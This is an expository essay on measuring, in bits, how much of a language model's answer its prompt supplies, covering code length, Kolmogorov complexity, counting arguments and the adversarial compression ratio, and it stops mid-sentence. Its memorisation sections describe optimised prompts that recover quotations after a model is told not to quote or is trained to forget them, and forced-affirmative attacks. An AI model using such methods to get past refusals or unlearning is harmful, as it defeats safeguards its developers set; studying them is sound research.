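# Measuring how much of an answer the prompt supplies

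## The problem and the units used to measure it

A language model's correct answer does not by itself show how much the model contributed, because part of the answer may already have been in the prompt. In recent years researchers have tried to measure that part, usually in bits, the unit information theory uses for the length of a message.

A model could give the same correct proof of a hard mathematics problem in response to three different prompts, and the proof would be evidence of a different ability each time. If a mathematician types in only the question, the proof is good evidence that the model can solve the problem. If they add a decisive hint, such as a line naming the substitution that makes the proof work, it is evidence that the model can finish the argument once somebody else has found the key step, which is most of the work in many hard problems. If they paste in a finished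 proof and ask for a clean copy, the output is evidence that the model can copy a proof it was given.

Anyone judging what a model can do needs to know which of these situations applies, and real cases are less clear-cut. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested three 2025 models on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high-school students. The evaluation group MathArena had already sampled 32 solutions per problem from each model and let the model pick the most promising one. Grok-4 scored 21.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang put the same models in a loop where the model drafts a proof and tries to improve it, a second prompt has it act as a grader and list the errors, and it revises until the proof passes the grader five times. The loop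 solved five of the six problems with each of the three models.

The prompts almost certainly did not supply the missing proofs. The solver and grader prompts that Huang and Yang print are general instructions to be rigorous, avoid guessing, and sort mistakes into critical errors and gaps. They are the same for every problem, so they can hardly contain the solution to any one of them. Some of the gain probably came from extra computation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 thinking tokens at a time (tokens are the word pieces a model reads and writes) and nearly always used them all on the first draft. Still, an evaluator who stopped at MathArena's scores would have badly underrated these models, and one who added a key lemma to the prompt would have overrated them, perhaps citing the same proofs as evidence.

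Measuring the prompt's contribution also matters to people dividing credit for a result. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) treats this as an economic question because, once models can produce proofs, programs and designs in quantity, a person's contribution may lie mostly in choosing what to give the model. It would be useful to know what that choice was worth, but counting the words in the prompt doesn't measure this, since a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt can be useless or harmful.

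No measure of the prompt's share of an answer can show whether the model remembered the rest or reasoned it out, because both count as the model's share. In January 2026, the model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some of these problems already had solutions in the literature, and Problem #397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the Olympiad team. A model may have worked out such a proof or remembered it, and the finished proof looks much the same either way.

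### Bits and code length

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Picking the answer to a multiple-choice question therefore takes 2 bits if there are four equally likely options, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens takes about 16.6 bits.

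Possibilities are rarely equally likely, so a sensible code gives shorter codewords to the likely ones. Under the best code for a given set of probabilities, something with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, which is called its code length. If a model puts 90% on the right option of a four-option question, sending that option takes 0.15 bits. If the model puts only 1% on it, sending it takes 6.6 bits, which is more than the 2 bits needed without a model. Each extra bit means half the probability, so the model would produce a given 20-bit text about once in a million attempts.

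For a longer text the probabilities of the tokens multiply, so their code lengths add up. Call the text whose origin is in question the target, y, and write y₁, y₂ and so on for its tokens. Given a prompt p, the code length of the target is

−log₂ P(y₁ | p) − log₂ P(y₂ | p, y₁) − log₂ P(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂) − …

with one more term for the probability that the model stops where the target stops. A 600-token proof costs nearly 10,000 bits at the flat rate of 16.6 bits per token. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of one half, the same proof costs 600.

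Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, gives a length of 0.15 bits a practical meaning by coding the whole text at once, even though nobody can send 0.15 of a binary digit. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the technique with the string "AIXI", in an alphabet of only A, I and X. The sender starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the numbers from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that range among the possible second letters in the same way. The model gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, and I gets the numbers from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the range again. At the end, the sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify a number safely inside the final range, which for this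 string takes seven digits, 0101010.

The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions. The receiver then finds the letter whose stretch contains the number, writes down that letter, and repeats the step inside that stretch until the text is complete.

The message takes about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability of the whole text. The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities at each step, which equals P. A string of m binary digits specifies a number to within a range of width 2⁻ᵐ, so m must be about −log₂ P for that range to fit inside the final one. Pass gives the standard proof that the excess over −log₂ P is always less than 2 bits, which is negligible when the text being sent is a proof that takes hundreds of bits.

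In practice, the sender and the receiver must have exactly the same probabilities. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that large models do not quite meet this condition. Rounding and hardware differences shift the probabilities slightly, and one small mismatch can ruin everything the receiver decodes after it. Someone who only wants to know the length can ignore this problem, because they can add up the logarithms without building the code.

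### Kolmogorov complexity

Code length in this sense requires probabilities, and for a single object it is not obvious where these should come from. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), Kolmogorov asked how much information *War and Peace* contains. He doubted that it makes sense to place the novel in a set of "possible novels" with a probability for each. His alternative uses no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of y, written K(y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y and stops when run on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program.

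Regular objects have short programs. The first million binary digits of π can be printed by a fixed program for computing π plus roughly 30 bits to specify the number of digits. Most strings have no such short program because there are too few short programs for all of them, and at most one string in 1,024 has a program 10 or more bits shorter than itself (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

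The conditional complexity K(y|p) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it can also read p. The difference,

K(y) − K(y|p),

is the information that p gives about y, also known as algorithmic mutual information. If p is a copy of y, then K(y|p) is close to zero and the information is all of K(y). If p has nothing to do with y, the difference is about zero. It cannot fall much below zero, because a program is free to ignore p. It also cannot rise much above K(p), because one way to print y is to build p first and then get y from it, which gives K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(y|p) plus a constant. A prompt, on this definition, never saves more bits than it takes to describe the prompt.

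This can't be used unchanged for the three-prompt problem, although it looks like an exact fit and Pass starts from the same formula.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above, say, a trillion bits. If that longer program were itself much shorter than a trillion bits, it would be a short description of a string that can't have one, which is a contradiction. A search can lower its estimate of K(y) by finding shorter programs for y, but it can't establish whether it has found the shortest. Such upper bounds are little help in estimating the difference between two complexities, because the true values could differ by any amount, in either direction.

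K also depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. The shortest Java program for y is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest LISP program, because you can put a LISP interpreter written in Java in front of the LISP program. The same holds the other way round. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference hardly matters for *War and Peace*, but it makes K unusable for a one-line hint, which may be only a hundred or so bits long.

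The most serious problem with using K here is that it ignores running time. Given only the statement of a provable theorem, a very short program on a universal computer can try every possible proof in order until one checks. It will eventually print a proof, though perhaps only after billions of years. The first proof in that order therefore has almost no complexity once the question is known, so a hint can reduce it by almost nothing. Kolmogorov recognized this problem and wrote that some short programs need computations "of a thoroughly unreal duration". Later versions of the measure limit running time or add a penalty for it.

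### The model as a shared decoder

An older idea, from Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, avoids much of this problem. The paper describes an experiment in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and is told the right letter after each mistake. In one example, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon replaced each correct guess with a dash, leaving only the 40 missed letters, and observed that no information had been lost. Given this reduced text, an identical twin of the guesser ("mathematically, not just biologically identical") would make the same guesses, right and wrong, and could fill in every dash. What the guesser already knows about English does not have to be sent, because the twin knows it too. Using a refined version of the experiment, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit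 per letter, compared with almost 4.8 bits for a letter or space picked at random.

A language model is a much better twin because it is easy to copy. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can convey the proof by transmitting only what the model lacks. If the model would almost certainly write this proof in reply to the bare question, the message is nearly empty. In terms of Kolmogorov's theory, the model replaces the universal computer. The constant disappears because the choice of machine is now fixed, and anyone who can see the model's probabilities can easily compute the lengths. Every figure now holds only for one particular model, but that is all we need to measure what a prompt contributed to that model's answer.

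This arrangement depends on not counting the size of the model itself. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their raw size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. When they counted the model's parameters as part of the message, 8.3% became 14,008%. Counting the parameters makes sense for someone who wants to store a single file, but not for dividing an answer between prompt and model, because whatever the shared model can fill in is the model's share.

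With the shared decoder in place, we can distinguish a prompt's length from how much of the target it saves. The length is the code length of the prompt itself. The saving, which later work calls the prompt value, is how many fewer bits the sender needs for the proof once the receiver's model has read the prompt. Some invented figures for a 600-token proof show how much the two can differ. In these figures, the prompt length excludes the question and counts a fixed 16.6 bits for each added token.

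| Added to the question | Prompt length (bits) | Bits still needed for the proof | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| A six-token hint | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| The full proof | 9,966 | 3 | 497 |
| An unrelated recipe of 600 tokens | 9,966 | 510 | −10 |

The recipe is as long as the proof, but including it slightly increases the number of bits needed to encode the proof. Pasting in the proof itself saves the most bits, but there is no net saving, because sending the pasted copy would take the same 500 bits as sending the proof, even if the sender used the shared model to compress it. The 200 bits still needed after the hint may mostly specify wording, since the code has to identify one exact text among many acceptable proofs.

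The hint is the odd line because it saves three times its own length. Kolmogorov's theory rules this out, up to the constant, because a universal computer could always rebuild the hint from its 100-bit description. A language model that answers straight away can't do this. It may be able to turn the right six tokens into a proof but still be very unlikely to produce those six tokens itself. So a short prompt shows that much of the text came from the model, because 100 bits can pick out one of the model's possible outputs but can't encode a 500-bit proof. It doesn't show that the model would have produced the proof without the hint.

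## The rule that a prompt must be far shorter than the answer

If a 100-bit prompt cannot encode a 500-bit proof, then comparing their lengths helps show whether the proof came from the prompt or the model. This suggests counting an output towards a model's ability only if the prompt's code length is far below the target's. Both lengths must be measured with a code that does not have the answer built in.

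The code must be chosen without sight of the answer. Otherwise, someone who already has the proof could design a code in which the single digit 0 stands for the whole proof, and the pasted proof would count as a one-bit prompt. The code could use a flat 16.6 bits per token, or the probabilities of a language model that never saw the answer.

Nobody seems to have published this as a test of ability. The closest statement is about memory. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a passage from the training data as memorised if a prompt "(much) shorter" than the passage makes the model reproduce it. Related ideas appear in work on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) and *Bits That Count* measure how many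 bits a model absorbs in such training, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how few of its parameters have to change. Anyone who wants the argument for prompts and answers has to reconstruct it, and it seems to need four premises:

1. With deterministic decoding, the model and the prompt together fix the output.
2. There are fewer than 2ᵏ prompts shorter than k bits, so these prompts reach at most a fraction 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ of all n-bit strings.
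3. If a short prompt reaches a long target that somebody fixed in advance, the target owes the rest to the model.
4. What the target owes to the model is ability.

### The counting argument

In greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. There is one string of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than k bits. If targets are n = 1,000 bits long and prompts are shorter than k = 900 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible targets and fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ prompts, so the prompts can produce less than one target in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. At 16.6 bits per token, a 1,000-bit target is about 60 tokens long, and a 900-bit prompt is only about six tokens shorter.

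*Total Pixel Space* (2025), a blog post about an AI-generated film, makes a similar calculation for images. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, while the number of possible images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than seven million digits. The post also points out that an image generator gives a different picture each time for the same prompt. Some of the bits in the picture therefore come from a random number generator rather than from the prompt or the model. Language models usually sample at random too, so the first premise often fails in ordinary use. It also fails when a model can search the web, unless the pages it finds count as part of the prompt.

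The count can easily be extended to random sampling. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, in which a prompt succeeds if it gives the right answer at least some minimum probability. If prompts can be at most a fixed fraction of the answer's length, then for any model and any question there are answers that no such prompt reaches. Because probabilities add up to one, a prompt can give a probability of at least one half to no more than two outputs, and at least 1/1,024 to no more than 1,024. Accepting a success rate as low as 2⁻ᵃ therefore has the same effect as allowing *a* more bits of prompt, and the fraction of answers within reach becomes 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵃ⁾.

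The count covers all strings together, so it doesn't rule out a short prompt for a particular target, and some 1,000-bit strings do have short prompts. But if the model were replaced with a table that lists a random 1,000-bit output beside every prompt, and the target were chosen beforehand, the chance that at least one prompt under 900 bits produces it would be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. So when a short prompt does produce the target, the model must already have held information about it. This fits an experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, who drew 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens and never found a prompt shorter than the string it produced.

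The number of possible prompts also limits how much of an answer can depend on the person asking. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Pain varies continuously, but there are only ten possible reports, so patients whose pain differs slightly send the same prompt and get the same advice. Mguni and colleagues use this to show that some error remains however good the model is. The example also helps divide credit between the prompt and the model. The report carries at most 3.3 bits, so if the model replies with two pages of advice, nearly all of it came from the model.

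### Cases that test the premises

The rule rejects a prompt that contains the whole proof, because such a prompt is at least as long as the proof. Yu and colleagues prove a result that also supports the rule. If a prompt far longer than the answer makes a model likely to give that answer to one question, it makes the model almost as likely to give it to any other question of the same length with the same last token.

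A better trick might be to write the answer in the prompt in a compact shorthand. Replacing each letter with the one 13 places further on wouldn't help, because the text stays just as long. But a shorthand as compact as gzip's output could convey every idea in a proof at about a third of the length. Under a flat count of characters or tokens, the compression ratio would be about three, although the model only expanded abbreviations.

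The remedy is to measure both texts with the same good model of ordinary language. Such a model assigns shorthand a very low probability, so the shorthand takes roughly as many bits as the proof it stands for, or more. The counting argument still works with these lengths. Prompts shorter than k bits can produce fewer than 2ᵏ outputs. Any output with a code length of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the code, so the n-bit outputs these prompts can produce have a total probability below 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾.

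But the code must not be too powerful either. If Kolmogorov complexity were the code, hardly any proof would be long enough to count, because a tiny program can search for one. The code must therefore neither contain the answer nor be able to work it out. In milder cases, how powerful the code should be is a matter of choice. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which produces thousands of characters, and treat such prompts as a grey area for memorisation. The rule has the same difficulty with them, because the output is long under a flat code and very short under a code that can count.

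Suppose instead that someone types a few random letters, receives 1,000 bits of nonsense, and then declares the nonsense to be the target. The prompt is short, the target is long, and the model did write it. But this result means nothing, because every prompt produces some output, and this output became the target only after the model had produced it. The third premise therefore requires a target fixed in advance.

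Real tasks rarely meet that requirement in full, because an examiner who asks for a proof will accept many different texts. Suppose that 2⁶⁰⁰ of the 1,000-bit strings are acceptable proofs. A random string then has a 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ chance of being a proof, so a prompt should be compared with 400 bits, and a 900-bit prompt is not short. Even the random table would have about 2⁵⁰⁰ prompts under 900 bits that lead to a valid proof. The target's length should therefore include only the bits that make the answer right, not those that fix its wording. This correction is hard to make in practice because nobody knows how many acceptable proofs a theorem has. Padding causes a cruder version of the same problem, since a person can make a prompt look short by pasting in an answer and asking the model to append a long text it has memorized.

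A memorised poem is a counterexample to the fourth premise. A request for Shelley's "Ozymandias" takes a few tokens, the target has been fixed since 1818, and the model supplies all fourteen lines, but this doesn't show that it can write a sonnet. Schwarzschild and colleagues reasonably conclude from this kind of evidence that the model has stored the text. In their tests, a small open model, Pythia-1.4B, could reproduce almost half of a set of famous quotations from prompts shorter than the quotations. They found no such prompt for sentences from news articles published after its training. At least for small models, then, requiring an exact text mostly picks out what the model has memorised. Anyone using the rule to measure ability needs separate evidence that the answer was not in the training data.

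Even when a proof is new, the model may have supplied only the easy part. A six-token hint can contain the one idea that nobody else had, while the 500 bits from the model are routine algebra, and this case would still easily pass the rule.

The rule fails in the opposite direction when the right answer is "yes". That answer is one bit, and only an empty prompt is shorter, so the model gets no credit even if it did a very hard calculation. This is reasonable for a single question, since a coin flip would be right half the time. But the problem extends well beyond yes-or-no questions. A four-option question has a 2-bit answer, and a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10 bits, which is less than one token of prompt at the flat rate.

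When an answer is too short to meet this rule, one can ask for the working, so that the target becomes a long proof. One can also pool short answers to many different questions under one prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, there must be more questions than tokens in the prompt for its score to hold up on new questions. With fewer questions, there are models for which some prompt does well on the questions tested but fails on almost all others, much as if it contained an answer key.

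### Prompts that steer a single token

The best-known experiments on what short prompts can reach break this rule, because their prompts can be longer than the answer. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrowed the concept of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a single token as the target. They then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token.

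| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real next token in the passage | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model found most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

Bhargava and colleagues found that a prompt of four tokens or fewer could turn some of the tokens a model had ranked least likely into its first choice. A token's original probability was a poor guide to how long the prompt had to be.

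These percentages are a poor measure of how much the models can do, because the prompt can be ten times as long as the target. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so at a flat rate a one-token target takes 16 bits and a ten-token prompt takes 160. There are about 2¹⁴⁴ ten-token prompts for every possible output, so even a table of random outputs would do very well in this test. Its one-token prompts alone would reach about 63% of the vocabulary, and its two-token prompts would reach practically all of it. The search also used the target to choose the prompt, so the 16 bits could easily have come from the person searching. The experiment measured how easily a prompt can control a model's output, which matters for security but is different from ability.

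The 46.4% shouldn't count against the model either. A successful search proves that a prompt exists, while a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so the figures are lower bounds, as the review *When control meets large language models* (2026) also notes. Finding the best prompt is hard in general. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for one question with greedy decoding, so no fast general method is known. On small sequence predictors, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why is prompting hard?*, found that even exhaustive search did not always identify the best prompt reliably. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that failing to bring out an ability with one prompt does not imply that the model lacks it.

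Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of more than one token to later work. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested whole outputs but scored them on a single property. In one experiment, they asked three small models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, then told each model over several turns how far off it was. Without examples in the prompt, none could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but with a single request and no examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing.

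The stories are long, but the target takes only 3.3 bits, because the tolerance that Cheng and colleagues allowed divides formality into about ten bands. The prompt states the wanted value outright, so by the rule the result shows nothing about the models' abilities. Yet following a plain instruction is surely an ability, and these models had it to different degrees. The result is informative because the researchers asked for many different values and checked whether the output changed with the request. A length comparison on one output can't detect such changes.

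### The waterfall that plays chess

An older argument in philosophy involves the same worry about who supplies the answer. Hilary Putnam, John Searle and others have argued that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. For example, the water in a waterfall starts in one of very many possible states and ends in another. If we can label the states however we like, we can choose labels that make the change from start to finish match the steps of a chess program. Because a waterfall would also count as computing, Searle concluded that being a computation can't be what gives a mind its meaning.

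One reply comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. To use the waterfall to win at chess, a player would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and translate the final state back into a move. No one has proved it, but it seems very likely that any workable translation would have to compute the move itself. The waterfall would then contribute nothing, because the player could get the same moves just as quickly from the translator alone.

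People also translate at both ends of a prompted model: one turns a problem into a prompt, and another reads an answer out of the output. If the reader needs a 500-bit key to find the proof in the output, those 500 bits count toward the prompt's length.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the rule, which limits only the length of the prompt, whereas complexity theory limits the translator's work. A mathematician might spend a month finding a six-token hint. Complexity theorists met a similar problem when they tried to define the hardest of the problems that computers can solve efficiently, meaning those into which all the others translate. If the translator can use as much time as an efficient solver, every problem qualifies, because the translator can solve the original problem itself, whatever the target problem is. So they allow the translator much less, for example only memory that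 grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

An evaluator can similarly use prompts written by people who could not have solved the problem, or prompts written by someone who had not yet seen it. Huang and Yang's Olympiad prompts come close to this, since they were general instructions that stayed the same for all six problems. The prompts were long, but their generality is better evidence of how much of the answer they supplied than their length is.

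### How short is far shorter?

Nobody has defended a threshold for ability, and the one used for memorisation is a convenient choice. Schwarzschild and colleagues set theirs at a compression ratio of one, so a passage counts as memorised if a prompt with fewer tokens can make the model produce it. They say that arguing for the right threshold is not their aim. They also tried a stricter threshold, which required the prompt to compress the passage more than SMAZ, a compression program for short texts, and far fewer passages counted as memorised. They mention that the prompt could instead be compared with how well a second language model compresses the passage, provided that model certainly never saw it.

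The threshold should probably be a difference in bits rather than a ratio, because the difference determines the chance that some prompt of a given length would reach the target by luck. For a 10-bit prompt and a 20-bit target, the ratio is two and the count gives a chance of about one in a thousand. For a 900-bit prompt and a 1,000-bit target, the ratio is only 1.1, but the chance is about one in 10³⁰. A difference of 20 bits is enough to bring the chance below one in a million.

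Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, then for long enough answers it barely changes the average number of bits per token. They conclude that short prompts do little for long tasks a model could not already do. But the theorem does not give a length below which prompts stop mattering for answers of ordinary length, because how long is "long enough" depends on the model. A small average change can also add up to a large total. Saving a hundredth of a bit per token over 10,000 tokens saves 100 bits, which makes the answer 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

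Luck is the easiest explanation to exclude, but the answer's surplus over the prompt must also be large enough to cover everything else the evaluator doesn't want to credit, such as ordinary English, standard notation and the choice among equally good wordings. A 20-bit surplus may be only phrasing. The surplus needed depends on the code used for the target and on how many answers would have been acceptable, so no single threshold could work for both a proof and a paragraph of news.

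## The shortest prompt that produces a given text

A user's prompt may be far longer than necessary. If a user pastes in all of "Ozymandias" and asks for a copy, comparing the lengths of the prompt and the answer suggests that the model contributed nothing, even though the title alone might have been enough. Measuring how much of a text the model can supply requires looking for the shortest prompt that produces it.

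Schwarzschild and colleagues built their test of memorisation on this idea and called their measure the adversarial compression ratio (ACR). For a model M and a target text y,

ACR(M, y) = (number of tokens in y) ÷ (number of tokens in x*),

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes M output exactly y under greedy decoding. If the shortest prompt for a 30-token sentence has 10 tokens, the ratio is three. With their threshold of one, that sentence would count as memorised if it came from the training data.

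The ratio was designed with copyright disputes in mind, and the existing tests had gaps. One common test gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. A developer can beat that test by telling the model not to quote. A looser test counts a passage as memorised if any prompt produces it, but almost every passage qualifies, because the prompt can contain the passage and ask the model to repeat it. Requiring a short prompt rules this out. The ratio is also harder to evade than the first test, since the search for a short prompt can try any string of tokens.

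The search starts from five random tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make the target text more probable. It chooses promising swaps using the model's gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input. If the search finds a prompt that produces the target, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it tries with five more. Even with a small model, one passage can take about ten hours on a single graphics card.

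### Famous quotations and fresh news

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, so the researchers could check what the models had seen. Pythia-1.4B could reproduce 47 of 100 famous quotations from prompts shorter than the quotations, and the average ratio for all 100 was 1.17. Shorter prompts also produced some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, mainly ones that appear all over the internet, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations than smaller ones.

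Because the search may miss a shorter prompt, the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true one, and a low ratio doesn't rule out that the model memorised the passage. The controls are stronger evidence than the threshold. The same search failed on every random string and every fresh news sentence, which is hard to explain unless the model had stored something about the quotations. Random search, used in place of gradients, worked slightly less well but gave the same pattern.

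Perhaps quotations are easier to compress than news, which is full of names and numbers. Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, and the share that passed fell from 47% to 11%, with an average ratio of 0.68. They take this as a sign that the test detects exact wording rather than ideas, which seems mostly right. But 11% still passed, though the model had presumably never seen those wordings. ChatGPT may have left some quotations almost unchanged, or a short prompt may be able to produce the original with a small edit. In either case, a ratio above one doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data.

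### Text that a model was supposed to forget

The ratio was most useful for checking "unlearning", which means removing particular material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the simplest case, Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations. The model then refused, but a new search found a few extra tokens that made it produce the quotation anyway. All five quotations they tested still had ratios above one. This is expected, since an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, but a test based on ordinary requests would have missed that the quotations could still be recovered.

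In a second experiment, the researchers did change the weights. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then ran the training in reverse on 5% of the pairs. After 16 steps, the model could no longer answer any of those questions word for word, but prompts shorter than the answers could still produce a considerable share of them. Because the authors were fictional, the model could only have learned the answers from that training.

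They also tested a version of Llama-2-chat that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much Harry Potter text was compressible after this training as before. The model still answered questions in Russian about the books. Attacks that did not contain the answer but forced the model to begin with an affirmative reply drew out 50% of the correct responses, compared with 57% from the original model. *Obliviate* (2025), which proposes a later unlearning method, checked its results by measuring the ratio for the first five sentences of Harry Potter.

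### Problems with the prompts that the search finds

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a ratio above one does not by itself show memorisation, and reports two practical problems. The first is in the released code, which checks each token of the target after giving the model the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. Prompts that passed this check often failed to reproduce the text when the model wrote on its own. The two should agree in theory, but tiny numerical differences can change one of the model's choices, and every token after that can then be wrong.

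The second problem is that the prompts often contain words from the target, which the definition allows. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-chat to produce a sixteen-word quotation beginning "Imperfection is beauty" by adding two tokens, "Iron imper", to a request for a famous quote. The second token is the start of the quotation's first word. This is fairly harmless when the model supplies fifteen more words, but more worrying when the ratio is only slightly above one, because the prompt is then long enough to contain much of the text in scrambled form.

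The example also leaves the request, "Give me a famous quote", out of the count. Those words narrow the possible outputs from all texts to a fairly small set of well-known sentences, so anyone comparing ratios between a chat model and a plain one would have to count them.

### Tokens are not bits

A more basic problem is that the ratio treats all tokens as equal. A token in an optimised prompt can be anything in the vocabulary, whereas most tokens in a sentence are easy to guess from the ones before. With a vocabulary of 32,000, an arbitrary token holds log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so 30 of them hold about 449 bits. A hundred tokens of ordinary prose, at 3 bits each, hold only 300. The token ratio is 3.3, but the ratio in bits is 0.67. The prompt has enough room to encode the whole text, so the counting argument doesn't show that the model supplied any of it.

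At these rates, a prompt of arbitrary tokens takes fewer bits than the text only if it has less than about one-fifth as many tokens. The average ratio for famous quotations was 1.17, so most of the quotations that passed would probably fail if the ratio were measured in bits with the same threshold of one.

The model may still have memorised the quotations. A prompt may have room for a text even if the model can't recover the text from it. A news sentence of 25 tokens at 4 bits each holds 100 bits, which would fit into seven arbitrary tokens, yet the search never found a prompt for a news sentence that was shorter than the sentence itself. Either the models can't decode such dense prompts or the search can't find them. The comparison with news and paraphrases, not the ratio, provides decent evidence that Pythia had stored many of the quotations.

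Schwarzschild and colleagues considered using probabilities but chose tokens, partly because a court could understand tokens more easily. They also noted that a developer can rescale a model's probabilities without changing its greedy output, which would make a measure based on probabilities easy to manipulate. This is a good reason not to take the code lengths from the model under suspicion, but they could still come from another model.

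Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does separate the two roles. One model, V, runs the prompt, and another, M, sets its price in bits (they can also be the same model). Given some context t, the complexity of a text s is the price of the cheapest prompt that works:

K(s | t) = min { −log₂ P_M(p | t) : V outputs s when given p and t }.

If the context is "1, 3, 5, 7, 9" and V continues with "11, 13" unprompted, the shortest prompt is the empty one and the complexity is zero. If the context is a list that starts with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" may produce the rest, and it counts for little because its words are common and fit the context. A string of gibberish counts for at least as much as it would under the flat rate, and usually more.

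As with any code used for these comparisons, M should not have been trained on the text. With a model that has memorized "Ozymandias", a prompt containing all fourteen lines would take hardly more bits to encode than one giving just the title.

Hernández-Orallo also offers a reason for a particular threshold, although only for puzzles in which a model has to continue a sequence. A prompt can always list the items, but such a list could continue in any way. For a puzzle to have one defensible answer, the rule behind it must be shorter than the list by at least the length of the shortest exception clause, such as "except Croatia". Otherwise someone could defend a different continuation with a description about as short as the rule. The length of the exception clause sets the margin, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick it. Proofs and essays have no obvious equivalent.

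### Prompts that a person could have written

*Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) excludes gibberish prompts. It defines the prompting complexity of a text t for a model f, written Ψ_f(t), as the length of the shortest *plausible* prompt that makes f produce t under deterministic decoding. A prompt is plausible if a person could read it and might have written it. In Cosma's example, Alice and Bob use the same model for their email. Alice writes rough notes and has the model expand them into a polished message, and Bob replies in the same way. The notes contain nearly everything either of them had to say, and prompting complexity measures how short the notes for a given message could be.

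This restriction also usefully brings token counts and bit counts closer together. If a readable prompt also takes about 3 bits per token, 30 tokens of it hold 90 bits instead of 449, and the ratio for the 100-token text is 3.3 on either count. The restriction rules out compact shorthand too. But somebody has to decide what counts as plausible text, since people also write telegrams, lines of code and lists of search keywords.

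People rarely want exact reproduction, so Cosma adds two looser versions. The first, soft prompting complexity, accepts any output within a distance ε of the target. The distance could be the number of changed words or the difference in meaning, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If ε is very large, almost any prompt qualifies.

The other version, behavioural prompting complexity, drops the target text and asks for the shortest prompt whose output meets a specification. If B is the set of all acceptable outputs, then

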